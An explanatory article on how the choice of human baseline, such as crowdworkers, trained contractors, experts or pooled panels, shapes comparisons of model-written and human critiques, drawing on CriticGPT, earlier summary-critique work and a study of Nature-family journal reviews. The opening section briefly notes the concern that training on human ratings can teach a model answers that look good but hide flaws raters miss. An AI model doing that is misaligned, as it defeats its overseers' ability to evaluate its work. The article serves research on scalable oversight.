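# Choosing the human baseline when model-written critiques are compared with human ones

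## What a critique comparison measures

In research on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, a critique is a written account of what is wrong with a piece of work, usually a list of separate points. The critic can be a person or a model. AI companies train models as critics mainly to check the work of other models.

The need for model-written critiques comes from the way companies train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model toward the kind of answer they rated highly. If the raters cannot see a flaw, training rewards it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) warned that a model might learn to give answers that look good but fail in ways people tend to overlook. Their remedy is to have a model point out flaws, since it takes less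 skill to verify a bug someone has pointed out than to find it. A person with a model's critique may therefore be able to judge work that they could not judge alone. In their experiments, people looking for flaws in summaries found about 50% more when they had model critiques.

Another reason to compare model and human reviews is the volume of code. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI argue that coding models soon produce more code than people can review thoroughly. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) start from the same shortfall in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* and ask whether a software project could run with little or no human review. Anyone considering this needs to know whether the model reviews as well as the people it would replace, and the obvious test is to compare their reviews directly.

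### How the comparison runs

A head-to-head comparison of critiques needs a flawed item. A person and a model each write one critique of it, and a judge rates both without knowing which is which. In an example from Saunders and colleagues, a model summarising the setting of a story wrote that it took place in a medieval kingdom, when it actually takes place inside the video game Minecraft. A useful critique of that summary points out the error.

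In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's code critic CriticGPT, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) showed judges four unlabelled critiques of the same program at once. The judges rated each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it named a particular bug the researchers already knew about, whether it missed any other severe problem, whether it contained a trivial or invented complaint, how concise it was, and how good it was overall compared with the others. Two judges were much more likely to agree on whether a critique named the known bug than on the other questions. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, though less so when they had a description of a deliberately inserted bug.

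Judges can often still guess whether a person or a model wrote a text after the names are removed. Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, gave four senior physicists 32 one-page research proposals, 8 by people and 24 by models. All followed one template, and the human texts had been through a grammar check to even out the style. The physicists still recognised the model-written proposals 79% of the time and the human ones 72%. Critiques may be easier or harder to identify than proposals, but a judge who can guess the source can favour one side. Some studies do not hide the source at all. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to assess human and model reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, on a sheet that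 labelled the model reviews as AI.

### What the scores count

Recall is the share of known errors that a critic reports. To compute it, researchers need an error set, which is a collection of work with known flaws. Some also limit how much the critic may say. Yang and colleagues, for example, have each model rank its comments by severity and count only the bugs named in the top few, because a developer will read only so many comments.

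Precision is the share of a critic's reported problems that are real, and it tends to fall as recall rises. A critic who lists everything that might be wrong will catch more of the true errors but also raise more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues saw this in their models, where those that invented more bugs also caught more of the real ones.

A nitpick is a reported problem that is real but too small to matter. Precision does not penalise it. A critic who reports ten spelling mistakes in a program's comments and misses the line that crashes it has a precision of 100%. Trębacz and colleagues handle this by putting a value on each comment:

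P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

For a nitpick, P(correct) is close to 1 and the last term is close to zero. But acting on it saves almost nothing, so the time spent checking it makes the total negative, and the reader would have been better off without the comment.

Win rate is the share of paired comparisons in which the judge prefers one critic's critique, with a tie counted as half. It combines recall, precision, nitpicks, length and tone into a single preference, in proportions only the judge knows. Researchers also use the term differently. Kim and colleagues report as a "win rate" the share of papers on which a scientist thought a model's review matched or exceeded a human one. Their measure counts a tie as a full win, so a score of 50% does not mean the two sides are equal.

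When a study has several critics, researchers often turn win rates into Elo ratings, a scale that comes from chess. Each critic A has a rating R_A, and the formula is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Equal ratings give a win rate of 50%, and a lead of 400 points gives odds of ten to one, or about 91%. Solving for the gap gives R_A − R_B = 400 × log10(P / (1 − P)), where P is A's win rate. The best-known result in this field is CriticGPT's 63% win rate against human critiques. The odds are 0.63/0.37, or about 1.70, and the logarithm of that is about 0.231, so the gap is about 92 points. (The unrounded win rate, 62.8%, gives 91.) That is a clear lead, but the human critiques still won the other 37% of comparisons.

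Only differences between ratings are meaningful, so a gap of 92 points depends on both critics. Comparing the same model with a human other than B would give a different gap.

### What goes into the human baseline

The human baseline is the human performance that researchers compare the model with, including who the people were and the conditions they worked under. Researchers make at least seven choices in setting it: whom to recruit, how long to give them, how much to pay them, which tools to allow, what they must hand in, which human score to report, and who judges.

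Recruits can be crowdworkers, trained contractors or domain experts. Crowdworkers pick up paid tasks through an online marketplace and usually get little training. Trained contractors do continuing evaluation work for a company, which gives them instructions and feedback and checks the quality of their work. Domain experts work or do research in the subject under review. Any of these recruits might have ten minutes or two days, and researchers might pay them by the task, by the hour or by the error found. Journal reviewers are commonly unpaid.

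The two sides often differ in their tools and required output, which is easy to overlook. In the *Nature* study, the models could open the supplementary files, run the submitted code and search the web. The human reviews were the ones the journals had already received, written with whatever tools and effort each reviewer chose. The models could make at most five points per paper and averaged 4.2, while the people had no limit and averaged 8.8. A cap limits how many errors a critic can report, but it may well help the models when the measure is the average quality of each point, because their instructions told them to submit only their most significant criticisms. Kim and colleagues' description of the cap as a stricter bar for the models is therefore debatable.

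The same reviews can give different results depending on the human score chosen as the baseline. Kim and colleagues had each scientist pick the best and worst of a paper's human reviews. The review by GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from late 2025, matched or exceeded the worst one in 73.4% of these judgements and the best one in 48.6%.

The judge might be another contractor, an expert, the work's author, or a model. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale (2026)* reports a survey from AAAI-26, a large AI conference that gave submissions a model-written review alongside the human ones. The judges in that survey were the papers' authors and the committee members who handled the papers. Of the committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review found concerns a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% agreed that it overlooked points a human would likely have caught.

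Model judges are cheaper, but they can favor model-written text. In the study of physics proposals, human reviewers gave human and model texts nearly identical average scores, 3.52 and 3.51 out of 5. Two newer models scored the same proposals and rated the model-written ones about a point higher. The risk is probably smaller when the judge's task is narrow. Yang and colleagues use a panel of three models only to decide whether a comment matches a known bug, and the panel agreed almost perfectly with human labels on a sample of 40 reviews.

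Readers can allow for all this only if the researchers report it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of what models can do in chemistry and biology. It calls for a description of the human sample and how it was recruited, the human scores, any differences between the human test and the model's, and how the researchers elicited the human performance. None of these items is specific to those fields. Practice in language research is looser. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) reviewed papers from 2023 to 2025 that used human evaluation of longer texts, and found that they often left out important details of how the evaluation was done, even though it gave credit for any mention of them.

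### One model, three headlines

The choice of people can change the result of the comparison, as an invented example shows. Twenty short programs each have one known flaw. A crowdworker finds 3 of the flaws, a trained contractor finds 6, the model finds 10, and an expert with two hours finds 13.

Suppose also that the judge prefers whichever critique names the flaw, and calls a tie when both do or neither does. A tie counts as half a win for each critic, so the model's win rate is 50% plus half the difference between its recall and the human's, whether or not the two critics found the same flaws.

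| Human baseline | Human recall | Model recall | Model's win rate | Elo gap | Headline it permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworker | 15% | 50% | 67.5% | +127 | AI finds more than three times as many flaws as a human |
| Trained contractor | 30% | 50% | 60% | +70 | AI beats trained reviewers |
| Expert, two hours | 65% | 50% | 42.5% | −53 | Experts still find more flaws than AI |

All three headlines are true, and the model's critiques are the same in every row. Averaging the three people, who found a mean of 7.3 flaws, gives a fourth headline, "AI beats the average human." Counting ties as wins gives a fifth. If the model's 10 flaws are all among the expert's 13, the model loses on only 3 programs, so it "matches or exceeds" the expert on 85% of all the programs.

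False alarms could change the ranking again. Suppose the model made 60 separate points, of which 10 identified real flaws and 50 were groundless, while the contractor made 8 points, of which 6 identified real flaws. The model's precision would be 17% and the contractor's 75%, and a judge who had to check every point might well prefer the contractor.

Views differ on which comparison to make. The first is that the model should be compared with the people who review such work now, under their usual conditions. The second is that it should be compared with the best human critics available, given the time and means to do the job well. The third is that the person and the model should have the same time, tools and instructions. The fourth is that researchers should score every critic, human or model, against errors already known to be in the work.

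## The case for comparing with current reviewers

Anyone deciding whether to give a review job to a model already has a human baseline in the people who do the job now, with the time and tools they normally get. The decision depends on how much better or worse the reviews would become, which isn't affected by how well a specialist who was never going to do the work would perform. In the earlier example of twenty programs, the model would find 4 more flaws than the contractor it replaced, regardless of how many the expert might have found.

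The argument is even stronger for companies that train chatbots. Training rewards the flaws that raters overlook, even if a better-qualified reviewer who never saw the answer would have spotted them. The company therefore needs to know whether a critic model catches what its own raters miss. McAleese and colleagues defend their human baseline in roughly this way. They claim only that their contractors are representative of those OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. They acknowledge that these contractors do not represent the best possible human performance, and that some people could surely outperform current models.

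Researchers compare a model's critiques with the reviewers' own to decide whether the model could replace them. To decide whether it would help them, researchers compare reviewers who have the model with reviewers who don't. A model can write worse critiques than people do and still help them, as happened in 2022.

### Summaries in 2022

Saunders and colleagues worked with contractors whom OpenAI hired and paid by the hour. All were fluent in English and most were native speakers. The researchers sent them instructions over Slack and sometimes checked quality by giving the same task to ten people and seeing how often they agreed.

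The contractors read summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and wrote down everything wrong with them. The texts were roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words long. Each question had a summary by the model, an honest one by a contractor, and a deliberately misleading one by the same contractor, with a flaw meant to be hard to find. Some contractors worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from the model and could adopt any of them with a click.

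The contractors had no time limit. The researchers asked them to take long enough to cover all possible critiques at least 90% of the time, but to read only as much of the text as they needed. The task took up to about ten minutes.

The contractors who had written the misleading summaries then checked whether anyone had named the flaw they had planted. Contractors working alone found 27% of these flaws, and those with model critiques found 45%, each with a standard error of 5 points. Those working alone missed nearly three in four planted flaws, even though they had no deadline and were told to be exhaustive.

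One worry about the 45% is that people may have clicked on whatever the model offered. To check this, the writers of the misleading summaries also judged whether each critique was valid. They accepted 73% of the critiques written without help and 71% of those written with it, so the extra critiques were about as sound as the rest.

In the direct comparison, contractors judged the model's critiques helpful substantially less often than human ones. The test somewhat favored people, since it used only answers in which a person had already found something to criticise. The model was also limited by its training. Saunders and colleagues trained it to imitate contractors' critiques, about 15,000 of them on this kind of summary, and used no reinforcement learning. They note that such a model is unlikely to write a critique that no contractor would have written. It could still help, presumably because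 it had learned from the whole pool and could show one contractor what another would have noticed.

In 2022, a company would have had good reason to use this model to help its reviewers rather than replace them.

### CriticGPT in 2024

For the CriticGPT study, McAleese and colleagues drew contractors from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python. Each received a question and ChatGPT's answer, which was mostly Python code, and wrote a critique. They could run the code, consult reference manuals, and decline a task. They took a median of about 50 minutes per critique and declined 4% of tasks, usually because the task was broken or not in English.

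CriticGPT was a GPT-4-family model that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning on contractors' ratings of critiques. Most of these critiques were of code into which a contractor had inserted a bug. When CriticGPT reviewed an answer, a search procedure sampled 28 candidate critiques and kept the one with the highest score. The score was a second model's prediction of the human rating plus a bonus for each extra comment. The researchers could adjust the critiques' length by changing the bonus, and the setting they mostly used gave four comments on average.

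The critics were tested on two sets of bugs. The natural bugs were ChatGPT's own mistakes that a contractor had already noticed during ordinary rating. Contractors had added the inserted bugs to the code by hand, and these were more severe on average and harder for people to find. Judges from the same pool of contractors compared the critiques.

| Comparison | Bugs | Win rate of the first-named | 69% interval |
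|---|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a contractor | Natural | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1 |
| Contractor with CriticGPT against a contractor alone | Natural | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8 |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | Natural | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8 |
| CriticGPT against a contractor | Inserted | Over 80% | not given |

A 69% interval is narrower than the 95% interval most readers expect. Converting the top row gives about 58% to 67%, still clearly above an even split. The 80% win rate on inserted bugs corresponds to an Elo gap of about 240 points, compared with 91 on natural bugs. The critic and the pool of people were the same for both, so the size of the model's lead depended heavily on the bugs.

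The contractors' critiques contained far fewer nitpicks and invented bugs than CriticGPT's, and ChatGPT's contained the most. The judges were told to favor accurate critiques without nitpicks, but they still preferred CriticGPT's overall.

Contractors who worked from a CriticGPT draft often deleted its comments and less often added their own. The resulting critiques were more complete than those of contractors working alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT's. They contained fewer false alarms than CriticGPT's critiques but more than the unaided contractors'. Their win rate was 60.4%, close to CriticGPT's 62.8%. The contractors helped mostly by removing bad comments, and whether that justifies their wage depends on how much harm a false alarm does.

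Two of the win rates in the table round to 63% and are easy to confuse. The paper's abstract reports 63% for CriticGPT against human critiques, while OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), reports 63% for CriticGPT against ChatGPT. The announcement gives no win rate for CriticGPT alone against a person. It opens with the claim that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform" people without it 60% of the time, which means that another contractor preferred the critique written with CriticGPT's help in 60% of comparisons.

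### Why the contractors fell short

McAleese and colleagues read the human critiques to see why they lost, and gave three reasons in order of importance: the contractors made fewer comments, they sometimes lacked domain knowledge, and some of the bugs were hard to find. The ranking is the researchers' judgement; they ran no experiment to separate the causes.

The shortness of the human reviews is a little awkward for the "current reviewers" view. McAleese and colleagues found that a critique with more claims is more likely to catch a bug. They could increase the number of claims for CriticGPT, but they didn't test a group of contractors who were asked for more comments. A defender of the comparison can reply that short reviews are what OpenAI paid for, so they belong in the baseline. That is fair as a description of the present, but a manager choosing what to do next could also ask reviewers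 for four comments each, instead of keeping things as they are or bringing in a model. This would cost much less than training a critic, and we can't tell from the study how much of the gap would have remained.

Missing knowledge may be partly fixable too. According to McAleese and colleagues, contractors clearly lacked knowledge that some tasks required, such as familiarity with a particular Python library. They were free to decline tasks but seldom did so for that reason. Sending each task to someone who knows the library might have closed some of the gap, though a company would have to find such people and keep them available.

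McAleese and colleagues put hard bugs last among the causes of CriticGPT's lead. A manager can do less about hard bugs than about the other causes, so the case for using CriticGPT would be much stronger if most of its lead had come from bugs that a knowledgeable and thorough contractor would still miss.

### A second look at "flawless" answers

The CriticGPT paper also checks contractors' ordinary work. McAleese and colleagues took ChatGPT training data that one contractor had rated "flawless", most of it unrelated to code, and had a version of CriticGPT without the search procedure critique it. When a critique identified a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again using the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless"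 answers that poorly only 6% of the time.

This is close to the comparison that the case for current reviewers requires. The contractors were the actual reviewers doing their usual job, and the model found problems in work they had passed. But the two percentages describe different sets of answers, so they don't show that critiques make a contractor four times as likely to see a problem. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and those were probably worse to begin with.

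An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a second contractor, working without help, would mark down 6 of 100 "flawless" answers. If CriticGPT flagged 25 answers, including all 6 of those, a contractor who ignored the critiques would still mark down 6 of the 25, or 24%. The critiques would only have picked out which answers to recheck, without helping anyone see the flaws.

Picking out answers to recheck is useful, since rechecking 25 answers takes less work than rechecking 100, but it is different from helping a person see a flaw. Some of the 24% may also be mistakes, because OpenAI acknowledges that contractors sometimes mislabel an answer after reading about a problem that CriticGPT made up.

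### What "models beat humans" can mean here

McAleese and colleagues describe their human group in several ways. They write in the abstract that the model finds more bugs than "human contractors paid for code review", in the introduction that it finds more than "qualified humans", and in the conclusion that "typical humans" can no longer consistently evaluate model output without help. They also cite models' results on PhD-level science questions for the last claim, but their own experiment supports only the narrowest wording. In 2024, contractors in OpenAI's pool preferred CriticGPT's critiques of short Python answers over those written by other contractors in the same pool.

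The comparison with contractors doesn't show how CriticGPT would have done against an engineer reviewing changes to a program she has worked on for years, because the test answers were short and came with no other files or project history. CriticGPT also raised more false alarms than the contractors, so the comparison doesn't show that it made fewer mistakes.

The contractors may also not have been working under their usual conditions. They normally rated ChatGPT's answers, which included pointing out problems, but writing a full critique over 50 minutes may have been quite different. McAleese and colleagues do not report how long the contractors spent on a normal rating. If it was much less, the study had the right people but gave them more time than usual, and CriticGPT's advantage over everyday rating may have been larger than the 63% result indicates.

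The reviewers' task matters as much as who the reviewers are. Trębacz and colleagues, whose lead author had also worked on CriticGPT, wrote in 2025 that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for deployment. They were building a reviewer for software engineers, who need a tool that can read the whole project, run the code and avoid wasting their time. In 2024, OpenAI had announced that it was starting to bring CriticGPT-like models into its rating work. Both statements are what the argument for current reviewers would predict. A win against the people who rate chatbot answers is evidence only about that task, so a company that wants to review its engineers' code has to run the comparison again with its engineers.

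### From 2022 to 2024

People wrote more helpful critiques than the model did in 2022, but two years later judges preferred the model's. Nearly everything else about the comparison had changed too, so the reversal alone doesn't show that models overtook people in the meantime.

| | Saunders and colleagues, 2022 | McAleese and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Work under review | Summaries of one aspect of a text | Short answers containing Python code |
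| People | Contractors fluent in English | Contractors with a median of five years of Python |
| Time per task | Up to about 10 minutes | Median of about 50 minutes |
| Training of the critic | Imitation of contractors' critiques | Reinforcement learning from ratings, plus a search |
| What judges rated | Single points, as helpful or not | Whole critiques, against each other |
| Who did better | People | Model |

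The change of task could explain much of the reversal. Saunders and colleagues say that their summaries were not really hard for people to evaluate. A contractor who reads carefully has everything needed to judge one. But code can depend on libraries that the contractor has never used, which gives an advantage to a model that has read the documentation of thousands of libraries. Comparing whole critiques instead of single points probably also helped the model, since it made more comments.

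Comparisons within the 2024 study are better evidence about the models, because the task and the people stay the same. On the inserted bugs, judges also preferred ordinary ChatGPT's critiques to the contractors', even though ChatGPT had no special training as a critic, so that training can't explain why models beat people on that set. The training did greatly increase the number of bugs the model caught. By a rough extrapolation, McAleese and colleagues estimate that getting the same result from a bigger model alone would have taken about 30 times as much computing power in the initial training.

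Measuring how much critics improved between the two studies would require running both models on the same items and comparing them with the same people, which neither paper does.

### Working reviewers since 2025

No study appears to have repeated the CriticGPT comparison with a newer critic and an equally well described group of contractors. Several studies from 2026 do compare newer models with people reviewing as part of their normal work, but the results are mixed.

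The study of *Nature*-family papers comes closest to a direct comparison. Kim and colleagues had scientists rate every criticism in the journals' own reviews and in the models' reviews for whether it was correct, significant and backed by enough evidence. GPT-5.2's criticisms met all three criteria 60.0% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer on each paper and 36.2% for the lowest-rated. An editor who replaced a random reviewer with the model would lose someone between those two, so the model would be an improvement on this measure.

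Current reviewers work as a panel, and a model can beat each member without being able to replace the whole panel. Journals usually ask several people because they notice different things, and Kim and colleagues checked whether models would preserve that variety. Two human reviewers made the same criticism in only about 3% of the pairs compared, while two models did so in about 21%. Swapping one person for one model would reduce variety little, since a single model covered 27.1% of a human reviewer's criticisms and another person covered 25.8%. But three models together covered only 46.3% of the criticisms people had raised. If models replaced all three reviewers, an author would lose about half of the specific criticisms and get others in their place.

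*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) compares the suggestions that human reviewers and AI agents made on real software projects. Developers adopted 56.5% of the human suggestions and 16.6% of the agents'. Over 95% of the agents' comments were about improving code or finding defects, while human reviewers also asked questions to understand the change, discussed testing and passed on knowledge. A comparison based only on bugs would miss these other contributions.

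However, adoption is an imperfect measure of quality. A developer may accept a colleague's suggestion out of courtesy or because the colleague has to approve the change. Neither reason applies to a bot's suggestion. The adoption rate also depends on what researchers count as adoption. Trębacz and colleagues report that developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of comments from OpenAI's reviewer. This rate is hard to compare directly with the similar human rate in the other study, because it comes from different projects and counts any code change that addresses the comment. They give no human rate from the same projects.

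Yang and colleagues compare agents with the record of past reviewers. Human reviewers caught some of the bugs in their collection before the change was merged into the project, and missed others that were found later. In its top five comments, the best agent, running Claude Opus 5, caught 79.6% of the bugs that reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed.

These two numbers are what a project needs to weigh a replacement, along with one that it would have to find for itself. If its reviewers catch a share p of all the bugs that anyone eventually finds, the agent working alone would catch

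0.796p + 0.642(1 − p)

The agent alone would catch more bugs than the reviewers as long as the reviewers catch less than about 76% of them. With reviewers who catch half of the bugs, the agent alone would catch about 72%, and the agent and the reviewers together about 82%. The estimate assumes that the agent does as well on the project as it did on the popular open-source projects in the study, but performance dropped by up to 25.5% on private code from one large company. The estimate also leaves out false alarms, because Yang and colleagues measure only recall.

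An advantage of a historical record is that researchers can test each new model against the same human work. The best score on the open-source bugs rose from 47.7% to 71.9% between February and July 2026, so model improvements alone can make a comparison with current reviewers out of date within months.

The human baseline is changing too. The contractors of 2022 and 2024 worked unaided unless the researchers gave them a model. By late 2025, according to Trębacz and colleagues, OpenAI's AI reviewer automatically checked every proposed code change at the company. A new model there would have to be compared with engineers who already have an AI review in front of them, because beating people who work alone would no longer show that it beats the current reviewers.

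## The case for comparing with the best human critics

The claim that models criticise work better than people can depends on what people are able to do. A person who misses a flaw proves much less about that than a person who finds one, because someone who knows the subject better, or the same person with another hour, might have caught it. CriticGPT beat OpenAI's contractors, but models could still be well behind good human reviewers. To support the broader claim, researchers would have to show that a model beats strong critics who have had the time and preparation to do the job well.

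Similarly, a chess program that beats most members of a club is good, but nobody would call it superhuman until it beat the champions.

Comparing with the best human critics also helps a company decide how to catch flaws that its usual reviewers miss. Suppose OpenAI's contractors can't see what is wrong with a chatbot's answer. If a specialist could, the company can send such answers to specialists. If the best specialists also miss the flaw after days of work, hiring won't help, and the company has to rely on models to check other models. McAleese and colleagues wrote that "typical humans" can no longer consistently evaluate model output without help, which could be true in either case.

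Researchers often already help models perform at their best. CriticGPT, for example, could submit the best of 28 drafts, while each contractor submitted a single critique. On this view, researchers who work this hard to find out what a model can do should make a similar effort with human critics.

### Four ways to score the same people

"The best human" can mean several things. In an invented example, Ana, Ben and Cho each look for flaws in two programs, and each program has ten flaws.

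| | Program A | Program B | Share of all 20 flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 2 | 35% |
| Ben | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| Cho | 3 | 3 | 30% |
| Average person | 3.3 | 3.7 | 35% |
| Best individual (Ben) | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| Best attempt on each program | 5 | 6 | 55% |
| All three pooled, without duplicates | 8 | 8 | 80% |

A model that finds half of the flaws beats both the average person and Ben. It loses to the best attempts, which combine Ana's work on the first program with Ben's on the second, and loses badly to the pooled list.

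Ben's 40% is the right baseline for the claim that no single reviewer in the group is as good as the model. The 55% is the baseline for checking whether anyone in the group could have done better on a given program, although nobody could have known beforehand to give the first program to Ana and the second to Ben. The pooled 80% measures what the three can find together.

The gap between average human critics and the best ones can be large. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026) asked nine teaching assistants on a programming course to write feedback on students' plain-English explanations of what a short piece of code does. Good feedback had to point out what was wrong without giving the answer away, so the task was close to critique but also involved some teaching. The assistants had no time limit, and each covered 30 of the 90 explanations. OpenAI's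 o1, now several generations old, covered all 90. Three researchers scored the feedback out of 10 without knowing who or what had written it.

The model averaged 8.50, and the mean of the nine assistants' averages was 7.91. But two assistants scored higher than the model, averaging 9.63 and 8.67, so it came third out of ten. It is therefore fair to say that the model beat the average teaching assistant, and also that the best two beat the model.

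The assistant who averaged 9.63 had worked on the course for four semesters, but another with four semesters averaged 7.77, and one with five averaged 7.03. Nine people are too few to prove much about experience, but the scores suggest that researchers can't find the best critic by reading CVs and have to test several people instead.

### How TasteVal set its bar

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) shows what it takes to build a strong human baseline, although for a different task. The benchmark tests how well a model designs experiments and draws conclusions from the results, an ability Jaffe and Sherburn call experimental research taste. The eight tasks are open-ended problems from AI research, in areas such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details secret so that solutions don't end up in models' training data. The model or person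 being tested decides which experiments to run, and a separate coding model, the same for everyone, writes the code and reports back. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours of computing on a single high-end chip, within an overall limit of 120 hours.

For the baseline, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to their tasks. They had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and the University of Oxford. Before starting, each expert spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field and writing a short review of what they found, knowing only roughly what the problem would be. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same coding model and the same limits as the models under test. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best human attempt on each task became the baseline.

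The main score is a multiplier that compares an expert's attempt with a model's. It is the computing time the expert needed to reach the final score of the weaker attempt, divided by the time the model needed to reach that same score. If the expert needed 40 hours and the model needed 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models, had a multiplier of 2.30, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Claude Fable 5.1 had a multiplier of 1.68, but its interval ran from 0.76 to 3.81, so it may have been no better than the experts.

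This comparison is a stricter test of the model than most. Each model's score is its average over six attempts per task, while the human score comes from the best attempt alone. Opus 5.5's lead therefore can't come from comparing one lucky run with a typical person's attempt. That lead is much better evidence about what people can do than a lead over the average human score would be.

With 24 experts and eight tasks, "best" here means the best of about three people on average. Ten experts per task would probably have raised the baseline on most tasks. The interval around 2.30 doesn't account for this, because it comes from resampling the tasks and the runs. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that the multiplier depends on their experts' skill, and that their tasks are easier to check than most research at AI companies.

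A strong baseline also shows what models still do badly. In the transcripts the researchers reviewed, the people who made the best attempts began by measuring how much results varied from run to run, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. A comparison with weaker researchers might not have revealed this difference.

A study of critique could copy most of this design. It could match specialists to the subject of each item, pay them to read up on it, collect several critiques and keep the best. Picking the best would be harder than it is in TasteVal, because someone has to judge the critiques and that judgement can be wrong. TasteVal's tasks are scored automatically, which leaves little doubt about which attempt won.

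### The top-rated reviewer of each *Nature*-family paper

Kim and colleagues faced this problem in their study of *Nature*-family papers. Scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms by people and models. If a criticism was correct, they decided whether it was significant, marginal or better left out. They judged its evidence only if they had rated the criticism at least marginal.

GPT-5.2 had 60.0% of its criticisms pass on all three counts, compared with 48.2% for each paper's top-rated human reviewer, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.009). Claude Opus 4.5 (53.1%) and Gemini 3.0 Pro (50.2%) did not differ significantly from the top-rated human, but both clearly beat the lowest-rated one.

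The separate ratings give a more mixed picture.

| | Correct | Significance of correct points (0–2) | Enough evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% |

Every model was wrong more often than the top-rated humans. GPT-5.2 still scored higher overall because more of its correct points were important. About 44% of the top-rated humans' criticisms were correct but minor, compared with 28% of GPT-5.2's. Human reviewers often list typos and small requests alongside their main objections, which lowers the share of their points that count as fully good.

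The score also doesn't reflect how many good points a reviewer makes. The scientists gave criticisms by the top-rated humans the top rating on all three questions 544 times, compared with 259 times for criticisms by GPT-5.2, which was limited to five per paper. (Some criticisms had two raters and so count twice.) An author might reasonably prefer the longer list. This may explain why the same scientists, when asked about whole reviews, thought GPT-5.2 matched or exceeded the top-rated human on slightly fewer than half of the papers.

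The abstract's claim that all three models exceed the lowest-rated human "across every dimension" is too strong. None of the differences in correctness is statistically significant, and Gemini scored slightly lower than the lowest-rated human on evidence.

#### How the study picked the best human

Kim and colleagues identified the "top-rated human" through a separate question, not from the scores above. After rating all the criticisms of a paper, the scientist chose the best and worst human reviews overall. Papers had about three human reviews on average and some had fewer, so the top-rated human is the best of a small panel, and a different person on each paper.

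Picking the best and worst reviewers from noisy ratings exaggerates the difference between them. Suppose that three reviewers are equally good, that 42% of each one's criticisms deserve full marks, and that a scientist's ratings misjudge each reviewer's share by about 10 percentage points (one standard deviation). On average, the highest of the three scores will be about 8 points too high and the lowest about 8 points too low. The best reviewer will appear 17 points ahead of the worst, even though they are equally good. The measured gap in the study was 12 points. Some of it is surely real, but the ratings were noisy. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they chose the same level of significance only 60% of the time.

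This effect is probably weaker here than in the example because the scientists chose the best review in a separate question. Some of it remains, since a scientist who had been too generous to a reviewer's points would also tend to name that reviewer as the best. GPT-5.2's lead of 12 points over the top-rated human would then be, if anything, too small, and its lead of 24 points over the lowest-rated human too large.

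The separate question can also make 48.2% an underestimate of the panel's highest score, because a scientist might name a reviewer as the best for one brilliant objection, or for covering the whole paper, when another reviewer had a higher share of fully good points. The published averages don't show which effect is larger. For the 27 papers with two raters, letting one scientist pick the best review and using the other's ratings to score it would reduce the problem.

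### What a group finds together

A group can find more than its best member, because its members miss different things. Suppose that each critic has a probability p of finding a given flaw, whatever the others do. Each misses it with probability 1 − p, and n critics all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one of them finds it is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

In the earlier example of twenty programs, the contractor found 30% of the flaws, the model 50% and the expert 65%. Two such contractors would together find 1 − 0.7² = 51%, about as many as the model, so the headline claim that AI beats trained reviewers would no longer hold. Three would find 1 − 0.7³ = 65.7%, about as many as the expert.

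Real critics gain less than this, because some flaws are hard for everyone. Suppose half of the flaws are easy, and each contractor finds 50% of them, while the other half are hard, and each finds 10%. A single contractor still finds 30% overall. But three contractors together find 87.5% of the easy flaws and only 27.1% of the hard ones, or about 57% overall.

Critics who notice the same things gain even less from working together. If two critics each find a share p of the flaws, and the second repeats a share c of what the first found, the pair finds

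p + p(1 − c) = p(2 − c)

Two people can find more flaws together than two models do, even if each model finds more than each person. If each person finds 30% of the flaws, and 30% of what one finds is also found by the other, together they find 51%. If each model finds 40%, and the overlap is 80%, together they find only 48%.

Kim and colleagues found a difference of this kind. They compared every criticism in one review with every criticism in another review of the same paper. The two criticisms matched in 3.4% of pairs from two people and 20.9% of pairs from two different models. These percentages make the difference look larger than it is, because human reviews are longer and so produce many more pairs that don't match. A person's criticism is compared with an average of 8.8 criticisms in another person's review, which gives about 0.3 matches. A model's criticism is compared with an average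 of only 4.2 in another model's review, but this gives about 0.9 matches. By this rough estimate, models repeat each other about three times as much as people do, rather than six times.

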